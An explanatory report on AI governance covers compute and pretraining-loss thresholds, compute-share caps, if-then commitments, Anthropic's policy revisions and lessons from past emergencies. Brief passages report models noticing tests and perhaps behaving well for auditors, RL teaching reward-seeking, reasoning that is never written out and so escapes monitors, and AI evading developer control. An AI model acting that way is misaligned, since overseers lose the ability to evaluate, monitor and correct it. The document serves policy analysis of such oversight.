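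Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, makes the problem worse. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators benefited when pretraining scale was the main driver of capability. Scaling required scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and the size of a training run roughly predicted what the model could do. Reasoning models make that prediction less reliable because the same model can solve more problems when it runs for longer.

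### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many took far fewer, and some of the models below the 10²⁶ line had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan went further. He thought that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. Since June, Anthropic had been calling for the legal threshold for large developers to drop to 10²⁵ operations.

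The disclosure also casts some doubt on forecasts that too many models will cross the compute threshold. If outsiders have overestimated training compute at other companies as they did at Anthropic, fewer models have crossed 10²⁶ than the databases indicate, and regulators who use that threshold have a lighter workload but a larger gap in their coverage.

International agreements may have a harder problem. Several proposals for slowing AI down depend on inspectors watching large computing clusters, because chips are easier to track than ideas. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposed regime that would make better training methods public. Its designers considered this safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use those methods. With the chips in the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If efficiency improves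 sixfold in a year, the same result then takes about 4,800 chips over the same period. Inspectors would have to watch many more sites each year, and a pause that depended on inspections could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the disclosure was less damaging. It covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. On this view, inspectors need to know how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and they can't learn that from the typical Claude model. Inspectors do need to know this, but Nesov's figures are outside estimates, and similar estimates had just proved too high.

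### A limit on loss instead

Two weeks before Kaplan's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pretraining loss measures how well that process has worked. A more efficient method can improve a lab's loss without using more training compute, so a limit on loss would capture gains in pretraining efficiency that a compute threshold misses.

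*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The laws impose duties for models above a threshold, but this limit would stop development at the threshold until safety work caught up.

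Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, reached about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He also expected the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at noticing when they were being tested. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, it would have taken about a year and a half to reach 0.70. If the fast decline continues, labs have until roughly February 2027 to agree on a limit at 0.70.

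Mowshowitz collected early reactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support, as did Cotra, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. A METR employee was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

Loss is harder to compare between companies because their models can split text into tokens, the pieces they process, differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If the first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Under a common limit per token, the second model would reach the limit sooner although it is no better at prediction.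 Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this particular distortion.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As his main evidence, he compared each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines figures reported by 凤凰网. Losses are comparable only within a company, because each company used its own data and units.

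| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. That gap is larger than the 16 points between Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's best internal model. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but not a ceiling, so a low loss suggests that a model has at least certain capabilities, but a high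 loss doesn't rule them out.

Anthropic's recent models fit the case for a loss limit better. 凤凰网 gives loss and scores for seven of them from June to November 2026, and the scores rise as loss falls, with one small exception. That pattern may not hold under a limit, because labs were free in 2026 to improve both stages of training, which a limit would prevent. The period from GPT-4o to o3 is a closer parallel to a limit, because pretraining loss hardly changed while reinforcement learning advanced. Capability rose a lot in that period, which supports Kaplan's objection.

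He also argues that a developer gives up little if its loss looks worse than it could be, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a low score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch a false report.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe by pushing labs towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. A mistake in one can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of what people wanted. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, Kaplan compared four models given the same round of later training. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5, the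 smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, which Kaplan called preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, so it could have scored better partly by behaving well for the auditors. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replied that the models used as monitors will also improve. Better monitors would help with reading what a model does, but may not help with reasoning it never writes down.

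### Several measures at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures for the share of its research done by AI, its oversight of AI agents and its allocation of compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host independent evaluators, who could test models that the public can't use. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model in AI research.

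A system like this needs a rule for when the measures disagree. Suppose there are three independent measures, and each misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If any one measure can stop development, the system misses only about 3% of dangerous models but stops 27% of safe ones. If all three must agree, it stops almost no safe models but misses 66% of dangerous ones. Real measures would often fail together, for instance when a model detects that it is being tested, so a system that stops on any one measure would miss more than 3% of dangerous models.

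Using several measures still makes sense, because reinforcement learning affects capability scores even when it hardly changes loss. But having more measures also gives companies more numbers to dispute. A single limit on loss is cruder, but outsiders can easily understand when a company has crossed it.

### Stored-up progress

Labs can keep improving their methods while a limit stops them from training a better model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's concerns, and it is the main worry of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which no company trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They judged that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

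If methods become six times as efficient each year and the limit lasts six months, a lab will end the limit with methods nearly two and a half times as efficient as those behind its last model, and it can use them all in one run. OpenAI's sudden gains in 2026 may be an example, if gw is right that the company applied two years of accumulated research at once. Someone might also leak or steal the methods before the limit ends.

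Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. The delay gives people more time to prepare, and it is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. Companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Larsen and colleagues expect outsiders would notice blatant manipulation of the figures and could tighten the standard in response. They would be much more enthusiastic if the agreement also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

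Larsen and colleagues are less sure that pretraining is still the bottleneck. They find it plausible that further training could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, developers could fully comply with a limit on loss and still bring about what its supporters most fear. Larsen and colleagues therefore see the limit as one part of a slowdown, and hope that a first working standard would make later ones easier to add.

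### A cap on compute for capabilities research

The AI Futures Project's preferred plan also uses compute, but measures it as a share of each company's total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit the share used to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. They suggest capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027, with the rest going to customers, safety and other uses.

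The cap avoids the weakness that Kaplan exposed in the thresholds because it counts experiments as well as the final training run, and a small final run can depend on a great many experiments. If compute is as important to research as Kaplan says, cutting it should also slow the discovery of better methods, so less unused progress would build up than under a limit on loss. Some overhang would remain, because a company that abandoned the cap could quickly move its chips back to capabilities research.

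Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting capabilities work from 64% to 15% of a company's compute leaves that work with less than a quarter of its original compute. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, capabilities compute returns to its original amount after about 13 months, or about 16 months if the total grows threefold a year. The calculation ignores whatever the company learns in the meantime, and nobody has tried such a cap, so a year is a guess at the order of magnitude.

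The hardest part of capping capabilities research may be deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects and that experts can apply without constant disputes. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work, and would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than miss one that speeds up AI development. Some useful safety work would then fall under the cap, because research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too.

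Larsen and Dean think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. Kaplan's disclosure came 16 days after they published. If the disclosure weakens the case for monitoring large clusters, governments will have to use part of any year gained to redesign the longer-term plan.

### When the trend holds and the rule fails

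Training compute grew about as fast as forecasters had expected. But a legislator who knew its exact growth rate in 2023 could still have set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. The threshold also depended on compute keeping roughly the same relation to capability, and that relation changed. A limit on pretraining loss has the same weakness, because loss can keep falling smoothly while reinforcement learning changes how capable a model with a given pretraining loss is.

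A planner can watch that relation separately from the trend. Every few months, for example, a regulator could take the 20 models with the highest scores on independent tests and count how many fall below the legal line. If more than five did, the regulator would automatically review the line. This is a signpost with a trigger, like those in the Dutch delta plans, and the regulator wouldn't need to forecast when efficiency will improve.

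But the regulator would need to know the training compute of models below the threshold, and a law that imposes duties only above the threshold gives the regulator no power to ask for it. In Anthropic's case, the public found out because the company chose to publish the information.

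## Commitments triggered by observed capabilities

Rules tied to training compute or pretraining loss miss models that get their abilities some other way. If-then commitments avoid this by requiring the promised measure when tests find a given capability, however much compute was used to train the model. Someone who doubts that models with that capability will ever exist can sign the same commitment as someone who expects them next year, because the doubter expects to do little more than run the tests.

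### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), starting with a capability he calls a tripwire. A model has this capability if its advice would give an amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and imagines an amateur who has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months.

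The developer of such a model may then offer it only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model until it can.

Testing for the capability is hard because researchers cannot ask amateurs to build real weapons. They can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests consist of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these is easier than advising a weapons builder, so a model that does badly probably lacks the capability, but one that does well may lack it too. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the capability is near, rather than waiting until it is clearly present.

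Someone also has to interpret the results and have the authority to delay a release. Some companies' policies involve the board of directors. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 from test to response. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for cyber risk if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In one relevant test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of its ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards, started a trusted-access program and published the test results.

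### Time to respond

As in the Dutch delta plans, the trigger has to come early enough to prepare the response. Let *W* be the time between the warning sign and the dangerous capability, *T* the time it takes to run the tests and agree on what they mean, and *B* the time it takes to build the safeguard. The developer needs *W* ≥ *T* + *B*.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon, and the developer's warning sign is a horizon a quarter as long, two doublings earlier. The tests take two months and the safeguard takes ten, so the developer needs 12 months.

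| Time horizons double every | Warning time | Spare time | Warning sign that would give 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 2 months | 30% of the dangerous horizon |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 4.8 months too late | 10% of the dangerous horizon |
| 2.5 months | 5 months | 7 months too late | 4% of the dangerous horizon |

A commitment that was safe at the doubling time METR measured in early 2025 would be almost five months late at the current doubling time. To choose the warning sign, the developer has to estimate how fast capabilities will grow, which is the kind of forecast the commitment was supposed to make unnecessary. The developer could choose an extremely early sign, but would then spend money guarding many harmless models.

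Results on the network-attack test suggest that companies may get only a few months' warning. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026. By April, two models could sometimes finish the whole attack. A company would have had about two months to prepare if its warning sign had been 16 steps, and about five months if it had been 11.

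Karnofsky expects companies to forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and he imagines a company hiring enough people to finish the safeguards by the predicted date. The commitment adds a promise to wait if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Without that promise, the protection an if-then commitment gives people would depend on the accuracy of the forecast. In the table's middle row, the company would hold its model back for 4.8 months, so it would lose revenue but would not expose the public to a model without safeguards.

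Planners can also sort safeguards by how long they take to put in place. A company can restrict access to a model on its own servers within hours, so it can wait to do so until a test shows the need. Security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service takes far longer, so the company has to start work on it before anyone observes the danger. Such security is useful against many threats, including some nobody has thought of yet, so a company has reason to build it even if it distrusts every forecast.

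### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was one of the first policies of this kind. It matched levels of capability with levels of safeguards. GovAI reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

In February 2026, the company replaced this policy with version 3.0. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with several successes. The policy had pushed staff to build better classifiers, which block dangerous material about weapons in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic had put the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 into effect for the relevant models in May 2025, at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original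 announcement.

But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

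Anthropic also attributed the change to slow government action and a shift in American policy towards competitiveness and growth. It added that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for more capable future models. A RAND report had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

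Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

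In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would now decide for itself whether a model's benefits exceeded its risks. He still thought abandoning the commitments openly was better than quietly breaking them later. One commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

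Anthropic could have dealt with ambiguous tests without weakening the pledge, by acting early as it did with ASL-3. Impossible safeguards are a more serious problem, because a promise to pause matters most when the safeguards don't exist, and Anthropic decided it could no longer make one in that case. Its position is easier to defend if rivals would carry on regardless, because a pause by one careful company might then do little to protect the public. Karnofsky had anticipated this and suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, which would release a company if a competitor that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model.

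Voluntary commitments are also easy to edit. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such frameworks, compares earlier and later wording at several companies. xAI once required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before release. The later text refers more generally to criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. Another framework had ruled out releasing a high-risk model externally, but now allows it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. That change may be reasonable, but outsiders who relied on the old promise need to know about it.

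### Thresholds that don't match

A company deciding whether to honor its commitment will also consider what its competitors have promised. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found substantial differences. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on how much extra harm the model would be expected to cause. Anthropic listed cyberattacks in an earlier policy as a risk whose threshold it had yet to settle, then dropped the category in version 3.0.

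In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI's framework required a response to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy required none to Mythos Preview, the stronger model. Anthropic could still take precautions, but it had made no commitment that the public could hold it to.

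The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike, since all three describe help for people with limited skills or resources. These thresholds can still be hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in April that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. It also wrote that many existing models would pass its upper threshold if readers took the words at face value, a reading it considered too literal.

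Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. For cyber risk, a company would have to add safeguards once a model completed the whole network attack even occasionally, using no more than 100 million tokens. The token limit matters because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time. Ten attempts could therefore miss a model like GPT-5.5.

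For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This is compatible with all three companies' existing wording, but by the time anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed, AI would already have made at least 15 months' worth of progress at the usual rate. The doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic in October is well below the threshold.

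A common threshold would also need someone to enforce it. Under California's SB 53, the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a standard shared with other companies.

### Cooperation near an uncertain threshold

Climate experiments like those Mengesha cites suggest why unclear thresholds make promises hard to keep. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute to a common pool by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

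The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game. In one version the students knew it was exactly 150, and in the others they knew only the range from which a computer would draw it. Before buying chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

| Threshold | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
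|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None for certain, one with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where Barrett and Dannenberg's theory had predicted it would. Once a group's total is inside the range, each further chip reduces the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the range. If the range is ten chips wide, an expensive chip saves its buyer €15/10 = €1.50 on average, and costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip saves its buyer only €0.75, so a selfish player won't buy it. A selfish player stops buying expensive chips when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

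The group would still gain a lot from that chip, which saves ten people €0.75 each. If everyone cooperated fully with a threshold of 140 to 160, each student would finish with €12 from these accounts. If nobody contributed, each would lose €4, which a separate €20 payment was meant to cover.

The students' promises are especially relevant to voluntary commitments, because students still promised to do their share when they were no longer doing it. As the threshold became less certain, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7.

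Mengesha argues that AI labs have the same weakness, because they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how the others would respond. Mengesha adds that cooperation collapses when the consequences of crossing the threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found in an experiment that cooperation survived uncertainty about the size of the loss. Labs therefore need a fairly precise idea of how much caution is enough to prevent a disaster, but they don't need to agree on how bad it would be.

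The experiment can't show how precise, because the figure of 15.8 depends on the payoffs in the game. Labs also differ from the students in ways that could help or hurt cooperation. There are only a few leading labs, they watch one another closely, and they face the same choice with every new model, so they can punish a rival that breaks its word. The students were anonymous and played for real only once. But a student who contributed less saved a few euros, while a lab that breaks its commitment could win a large market. The students' contributions also added up, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, whereas careful labs may not be able to make up for one that releases a dangerous model.

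Labs that agreed on a shared threshold would know what they owe one another, even if nobody knew where the real danger begins, but they might still not comply. The students also had a safe target they could agree on. In the version with the widest range, a total of 200 chips would have made every group safe. This was the most common proposal, but it failed because each student still did better by letting others contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, countries need enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Labs would probably need something similar, such as a regulator that can block a release. A rough threshold is still worth having, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain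 threshold than with none.

### Automatic responses and room for judgment

Even with an enforcer, someone has to decide how much should happen automatically. Sarma and colleagues distrust automatic trip wires because planners can't easily specify a capability threshold in advance, experts will dispute its significance when a model crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They instead recommend triggers that only prompt a reassessment. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research, officials would have to revisit any plan that assumed long timelines.

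The case for fixing the response in advance is that a company will be under pressure to release the model when it gets the test result. Customers are waiting for the finished model, and a competitor may be about to release its own. Everyone involved has a reason to read an ambiguous result as a safe one, and a small exception for one model makes the next exception easier. Mengesha adds that without prior agreement, companies and officials will have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis. But a badly placed threshold can undermine a commitment, because false alarms reduce its credibility and create pressure to relax it.

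Anthropic's experience provides evidence both for and against fixed commitments. The company built safeguards because its policy required them, and it might not have done so if it had only promised to reassess. Its later thresholds proved as hard to specify as Sarma and colleagues would expect, and the company rewrote the policy before its models reached them.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that countries share rules for when to raise the alarm about an AI incident, but that each decide under its own laws how to respond. Its flowchart uses eight criteria to sort an incident into one of three outcomes: mobilizing an international response, alerting other countries, or taking no international action.

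Some events would trigger an alarm immediately, without confirmed harm. These include the theft of a model that could greatly help attackers, an AI system that evades its developer's control, and expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may see such an event as it happens but cannot observe the harm that follows elsewhere, so a rule that required confirmed harm could take effect too late. For other incidents, officials would check how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could become irreversible.

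Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and variations on them, and found several gaps. Rules that assess incidents one at a time miss harm that builds up across many small ones, such as large-scale manipulation. Some legal definitions are too vague to apply under time pressure. Developers may also lack the necessary data. One Russian influence campaign produced no signal in any AI developer's systems, and people discovered it only through intelligence work, journalism and media audits. Because this was a paper exercise, it couldn't show whether governments would raise the alarm during a real emergency.

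A lab could divide its own commitments in a similar way. If a test came back positive, the lab would automatically stop the release and send the result to a regulator within a day. Named people would then have a month to choose the safeguards. A false alarm would delay the release by a month at most, so the lab would have less reason to abandon the rule. But if the safeguards weren't ready after that month, the lab would still need a reason to keep waiting.

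## Plans that met unforeseen events

An if-then commitment names its trigger in advance, so it covers only dangers that someone thought to write down. Several of the largest emergencies of the past 25 years were missing from planners' lists or were described there in a misleading way. For each one, we can compare what planners forecast with what happened, and look at which preparations helped and what people had to improvise.

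### Influenza plans and COVID-19

Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In the 2017 public edition, officials estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the UK. They assessed other new infectious diseases separately and expected an outbreak to kill up to about 100 people. COVID-19, which belonged to this second category, killed more than 200,000. That is well within the range for flu, but some 2,000 times the figure for other new infectious diseases.

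Preparations that depended on the disease being flu did little good. The government had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, which acts on influenza viruses but not coronaviruses. Its 2011 strategy held that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources, so officials had no worked-out plan for a lockdown or large-scale contact tracing. Mengesha and colleagues emphasize that people could pass on COVID-19 without feeling ill. The planners had not allowed for that.

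Britain had a reputation as one of the best-prepared countries, according to VaccineNation's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", as Ireland (2024) reports in *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*. In the Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), she warned that there will be another pandemic. One of her ten recommendations was to stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk.

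Hallett also found that there might have been fewer deaths and less economic damage if the country had been better prepared, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, though this can't be tested. The choice of which disease to plan for doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024) summarizes a further finding that the planning structures were too complex, and they would have been just as complex in a flu pandemic.

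Some of the flu preparations did carry over to Covid-19. Officials turned a draft bill of emergency powers for a flu pandemic into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Researchers had kept several study protocols on standby since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and adapted some of them within weeks. Officials improvised the scheme that paid furloughed workers' wages in days, but it worked because the tax authority already collected payroll data every month through a system built for other purposes.

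Planning for one kind of disease can help with the next if the two happen to be similar, as they were in South Korea. After an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that laboratories could use unapproved tests in an emergency. It approved its first test for COVID-19, also caused by a coronavirus, under that law in early February 2020.

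### Vaccine platforms and Fast Grants

A vaccine platform is a way of making vaccines in which only the part specific to a pathogen changes from one vaccine to the next. In an mRNA vaccine, that part is a genetic sequence that cells read to make a harmless piece of the virus. The developer of a new vaccine can therefore reuse the manufacturing process and much of the safety evidence from earlier trials.

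Funders paid for such platforms years before anyone had heard of COVID-19. DARPA, the American defense research agency, awarded Moderna up to $25 million in 2013. By 2017, government scientists working on MERS had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that immune systems recognize best. They and Moderna had also been planning a drill to design a Nipah virus vaccine as fast as they could. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, the team switched targets and settled on a design within days, and the first volunteer received a dose 63 days later.

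Much of what followed was improvised. The US government committed more than $10 billion to developing vaccines and buying them in advance, and companies built production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Without that money, a vaccine designed in January might still have been in trials at the end of the year.

Some vaccine platforms developed before the pandemic did not produce a usable COVID-19 vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017 to fund this kind of work, had backed a platform at the University of Queensland. The developers abandoned its COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests. Merck used the viral vector from its successful Ebola vaccine, but the immune response was weak and the company stopped development in January 2021. A funder who had backed only one platform in 2017 could easily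 have picked one of these. Moderna had no licensed product before the pandemic, so as late as 2019 a skeptic could have called the spending on its platform wasted.

Fast Grants differs from the earlier cases because almost none of it existed before the pandemic. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the software executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu offered scientists money for COVID-19 research, with a short application form and a decision within 48 hours in the first round. They raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants. In a survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant. The true share is probably lower, because recipients tend to overstate how much they needed the money.

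Cowen already ran a small grant program at George Mason University, and Fast Grants used its legal home and payment system. The founders also knew rich people who would take their calls. Once there was a place to send money, it arrived within days, which weakens the case that funders need a large standing reserve. But every donor could see the pandemic, and a theft of model weights that only a few specialists understood might not raise $50 million in a week.

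### Twelve scenarios about terrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out which response functions the country needed, an early example of capability-based planning. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and a flu pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the emphasis on terrorism skewed the resulting list of functions.

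The skew comes from ranking each function by the number of scenarios that require it. A function needed in four of the terrorism scenarios then outranks one needed in all three natural disaster scenarios. Hurricanes strike the United States almost every year, so the count gave them too little weight.

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, and forecasters had predicted the landfall well over two days ahead, so the failures can't simply be blamed on the list or the forecast. The part of the response that worked best relied on a general capability. The Coast Guard rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people, using crews who practice rescue all year and local commanders who could act without waiting for orders. Much of the rest of the response, including shelter and transport out of the city,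 was improvised late.

The terrorism planning was not necessarily wasted, because nobody knows how many attacks it deterred or disrupted. Planners in 2004 also had good reason to worry about another attack. The clearer mistake was basing most of the list on a recent event.

### The collapse of FTX

The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 caused a financial emergency in AI safety. The FTX Future Fund had started giving money away that February and had committed about $160 million by September, some of it to AI safety. In September it also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Seven weeks later its whole staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

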